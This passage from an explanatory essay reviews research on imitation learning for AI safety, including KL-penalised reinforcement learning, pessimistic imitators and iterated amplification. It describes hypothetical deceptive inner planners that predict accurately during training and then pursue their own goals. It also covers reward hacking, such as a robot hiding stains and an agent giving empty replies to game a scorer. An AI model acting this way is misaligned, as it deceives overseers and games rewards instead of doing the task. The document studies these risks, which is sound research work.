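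Grilo (2024) posted a draft of the paper on a discussion forum, where Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody could, so we can't infer from history what people would do if they had the ability. He would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power long before that point, and that a good imitator would too. Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people want humanity to die out, and an agent could imitate them.

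Barnett is right about the history. The claim that few people would accept extinction is more secure, and Barnett is fairly confident of it too. But even a few may be too many if a system imitates a whole population. If one person in 10,000 would cause a disaster when given the means, a faithful imitator would cause one once in every 10,000 times it had the means, and developers might give it the means millions of times. The choice of supervisors therefore matters as much as how accurately the system copies them.

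### Could an imitator contain a dangerous planner?

People plan, so a system that predicts them well may have to learn some form of planning. Krueger (2019) worries in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that it will learn the wrong form. A person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the system learns to plan without that limit. Training tends to favour simple explanations, and "achieve this goal" is often simpler than "achieve this goal as a person would". For example, a person who wants a clean kitchen stops cleaning at some point, but a planner without limits might lock everyone out to keep it clean.

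Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings show many people stopping early and settling for results that are good enough. An unlimited planner would predict these people's behaviour badly, so training would correct it. A system that behaved like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would need a more complicated rule than one that behaved like a person in all of them.

This reply works when the recordings distinguish the two kinds of planner, but they may not always. If no recorded task lasts longer than a day, a system that plans a day ahead and one that plans a century ahead might predict the recordings equally well. Which one emerges then depends on the training method. Krueger is also unsure how serious the problem is, and notes that small copying mistakes may be harmless and that designers could try to exclude planners from the policy class.

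Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. Some part of the system must make those choices in pursuit of accuracy, and almost any goal is easier to reach with control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever influenced a calculation that ends in a prediction, so the simplest account of what its choices do leaves out the outside world and gives it no reason to seek power there. Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends can do such reasoning itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out. To predict a thief's next sentence, a system may have to work out how to rob a bank, but it outputs only the sentence.

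Two more arguments concern what the system believes its data is. Gwern Branwen imagined a system that comes to believe it is in a story about an AI that conquers the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would write what a human author would write, and no human author can produce a plan that works. Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data, and that they will insert a few well-timed false observations to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter object that these beings would have to pick out our world from all those worth influencing. They argue that an explanation that picks out our world directly is simpler because it can leave out the beings. Christiano considers the argument possibly correct, but not likely to be.

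The argument hardest to dismiss comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) by Hubinger and colleagues, who wrote about reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation. Suppose training produces a network that contains a planner with a goal of its own. The planner understands that a bad prediction will change the network's weights, which could alter its goal, so it predicts people accurately until training ends and then pursues its goal. It predicts every recording as well as a network that only imitates, so log loss can't be used to distinguish the two.

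Cohen and Hutter first question why the planner would believe that the world continues after its calculation ends, or that it will later run outside training, since it needs neither belief to predict people. They also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. Some part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the planner only approves the result. A part that always approved would work equally well. Each update therefore tends to change the planner's weights into something more useful for prediction, and the planner can't prevent this because approving is its only safe choice.

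The second reply is stronger because it relies on what training does to the weights, regardless of what the planner believes. Cohen and Hutter still call it "not a knockdown argument". It is weaker if the planner shares weights with the part that imitates people, and language models use the same weights for every token. Cohen and Hutter expect training to erode even a shared planner, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would slowly lose its ability to recognise music if it were then trained only on pictures. This makes a hidden planner unlikely in a pure imitator, but doesn't rule one out.

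### When the copy is imperfect

All this assumes the system imitates people well. Christiano gives up the copycat's guarantee because realistic systems can't match people exactly. Such systems may instead settle on something like the block-stacking robot's constant failure.

Behaviour cloning also heavily penalises a robot that never does something its supervisor does, but hardly penalises one that occasionally does something she never would. Suppose a robot copies its supervisor perfectly in 99 per cent of attempts and in the rest rinses the cups in bleach, which she would never do. The KL divergence from supervisor to robot, which cloning lowers, is only $\ln(1/0.99)\approx0.01$, while the divergence from robot to supervisor is infinite. A 1 per cent error rate that would be tolerable if the errors only left cups dirty is unacceptable if they poison someone.

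### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Many developers combine imitation with reward. They first train an imitator, $\pi_0$, and then look for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E^{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

The second term penalises the agent for deviating from the imitator's behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar penalty in AlphaStar mainly helped the agent explore. In language models, the penalty is also meant to prevent reward hacking.

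As before, the best policy gives each run $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as updating a belief, where the imitator supplies the initial belief about what good behaviour looks like and the reward acts as evidence.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same formula to compare any two outputs. The ratio of their probabilities is their ratio under the imitator multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose the imitator turns a stained cup to the wall once for every million times it washes one, and this trick earns 1 more reward than washing. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward multiplies the ratio by about 22,000, so the robot hides the stain once for every 45 washes. Halving the penalty to $\beta=0.05$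 makes it hide the stain about 485 times for every wash.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, left the penalty out. Another option is to make the reward cautious about unfamiliar answers. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), agents trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty, while agents trained on a pessimistic reward did better without it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves a related benefit for systems that write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, though only in a simplified setting.

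### How an uncertain imitator weakens the penalty

The penalty measures the agent's distance from the imitator, but safety depends on its distance from the supervisor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to an imitator while behaving in ways the supervisor never would.

Their imitator is idealised and considers every computer program that might describe the supervisor. It starts with more confidence in shorter programs and shifts its confidence towards those that predict her well. Suppose one program describes her accurately, and a second is identical except for an added instruction to do whatever earns the most reward once snow has fallen in July. Until that happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no recording can distinguish them. If the instruction adds $\Delta$ bits, the imitator's confidence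 in the longer program remains at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its confidence in the shorter one.

When the snow falls, an agent that seeks reward can start to behave as the longer program describes. The imitator already gives this behaviour a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$, so the agent's total KL divergence from the imitator is at most $\Delta\ln 2$, however long the agent behaves this way. If $\Delta$ were 30, this limit would be about 21. The supervisor's good character doesn't change the limit, because the imitator can't be sure how she would act in a situation it has never seen.

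More recordings help very little. They make more kinds of event familiar, so the agent has to wait for an unfamiliar event that is more complex, meaning it takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

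Total variation distance would be a worse basis for the limit than KL divergence, even with an exact copy of the supervisor. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets the agent move 1 per cent of its probability to any behaviour, including behaviour the supervisor would never show. A limit on the KL divergence from agent to supervisor at least excludes any behaviour she gives zero probability.

No computer can run the idealised imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also experimented with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. The researchers couldn't find a fixed penalty for diverging from Mixtral that worked, because the agent either ignored the penalty after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned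 anything. They instead capped the total KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation.

The teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the program rated each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 out of 1. Because empty replies are short, many fit in one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few, because Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more of them. Agents with a limit of 20 also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the trained one 85 per cent of the time with a limit of 10 and 89 per cent with a limit of 20.

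A limit of 10 lets the agent always do something that the imitator does in only one conversation in $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them. Their doubt is a guess about the data, and a silent teacher is far from catastrophic. The experiment also doesn't test whether the behaviour with the highest reward is usually simple, which the theory requires. It does show that reinforcement learning can find and amplify simple behaviour that an imitator rarely produces, even under a fairly tight limit.

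### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the supervisor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose a robot with two such descriptions finds an unfamiliar pan. Under one, the supervisor would scrub the pan with probability 0.8 and use bleach with probability 0.2, while under the other she would certainly scrub it. The robot therefore scrubs with probability 0.8, never uses bleach, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 asks her what to do.

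If the true description is in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the supervisor does. Let $\mu$ be her policy and $\nu$ the pessimistic imitator. Then, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\nu),$$

so an agent that stays within a given distance of the imitator also stays within that distance of her. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

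The method builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which proves that requests for help become rarer over time. Specifically, the sum of the cubed probabilities of a request at each step is finite, even over infinitely many steps. The decline can still be slow: if the probability falls almost in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of steps, it is about 1 per cent after a million steps.

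Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the set of descriptions, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

Even a perfect version would limit what the agent can achieve. If the supervisor would never soak a dozen cups, no agent within a finite distance of her can do it, and its reward can't exceed $J_{\text{dem}}$. The penalty is also the same for good and bad surprises, so a Go move that people play once in 10,000 games incurs a penalty of $\ln 10{,}000\approx9.2$ whether it is brilliant or a blunder. The agent can still do better than people by consistently choosing the best of what they might do. Cohen and colleagues expect this to produce "decently-superhuman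 performance" but accept that the approach may rule out much better performance.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) thinks developers won't accept such a limit. Byrnes agrees that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they copy aren't. But to go far beyond human knowledge, a system has to search for actions that achieve its goals, and that search will be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent this. Byrnes therefore expects the protection to disappear, either because language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and another kind of AI overtakes them, or because developers add this kind of search to language models.

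The mathematical proofs of October 2026 are evidence that systems built on language models can go beyond what people know. They came from companies that add reinforcement learning to imitation, so they fit the second possibility better than the first. They don't show that such a system must be ruthless. One reader suggested that a system that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it learns to search. Byrnes replied that the influence of imitation would fade as the system kept learning from results. Neither has evidence from a system that has run long enough to settle this.

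### Copying a person who has help

Christiano's way past human level keeps imitation and improves the supervisor. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call it *iterated amplification*. One round works like this:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard for her and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current system answer the easier questions.
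3. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The system trains to predict her final answer from the original question alone.

In the next round, the supervisor works with the improved system. To compare two designs for a city's public transport, for example, she might ask it separately about cost, usefulness and risk, then decide how much each matters. The system would learn her values from how she combines the answers, without anyone writing down a reward. A second network learns to imitate her part of the work to save her time.

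One test shows how the system's ability can grow. The system is given a table that maps each of 64 numbers to another, and has to say where a number ends up after up to 63 moves. At first the supervisor can follow two or three moves by looking them up in the table. Once the system has learned to do this, she can follow four to seven moves by asking it where half the moves lead, asking it again from there, and looking up one more move if the total is odd. Each round roughly doubles her reach, so by the fifth she can follow 63 moves.

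*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of this process as a huge tree of people who consult one another. If each person asks three questions, the tenth level down has $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, people. If the copies were exact, every answer would be one that such a group could have given. The safety argument for imitation would then also cover abilities that no single person has, as long as the group as a whole behaved as well as its members.

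In practice, copies are inexact, and their errors can accumulate. Suppose the first system is right 99 per cent of the time, each harder question needs three correct answers from the level below, and each round of copying introduces mistakes in another 1 per cent of answers. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, accuracy falls to 96 per cent after one round, 88 after two, 67 after three and 30 after four. The supervisor can catch some errors by asking the same question in different ways. In the tests, a program that searched for routes through a network checked its helpers' answers and reported when they were inconsistent. But this kind of check can miss errors when copies of one system all make the same mistake.

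The system may also run out of capacity. In each round, a single network must do in one step what a whole team did in the previous round, and at some point no policy in its class will match the team. It is then in the position of the block-stacking robot, with a supervisor whose abilities keep growing. Hubinger adds that some hard problems may require a flash of insight that dividing them into easier questions can't replace. A hidden planner could also develop in one of the rounds. Hubinger proposes that a person, helped by the previous system, inspect each new one, but a new system might be able to hide its aims from her.

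Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five small tasks of this kind. The system learned them almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program took the person's place, so the tests don't show whether people can divide up realistic problems well enough. At each level of difficulty, the trained system was also less accurate than the assisted supervisor it copied.

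Later systems have tested parts of the idea. In *I2D2* (2022), a language model repeatedly trained on its own statements after a separate critic had removed the invalid ones. The share of valid statements before filtering rose from 45 to 58 per cent, then only to 62. *SAGE-32B* (2026) calls its method "Distillation and Amplification", but the supervisor is a larger DeepSeek model, so this is closer to ordinary distillation. Neither system copies a person who works with its earlier versions.

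The most successful system related to iterated amplification is AlphaGo Zero, but the results of its games corrected its mistakes in every round. Iterated amplification has only the supervisor's judgement to correct mistakes. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei left tests on realistic tasks to future work, and the two later systems don't provide those tests.
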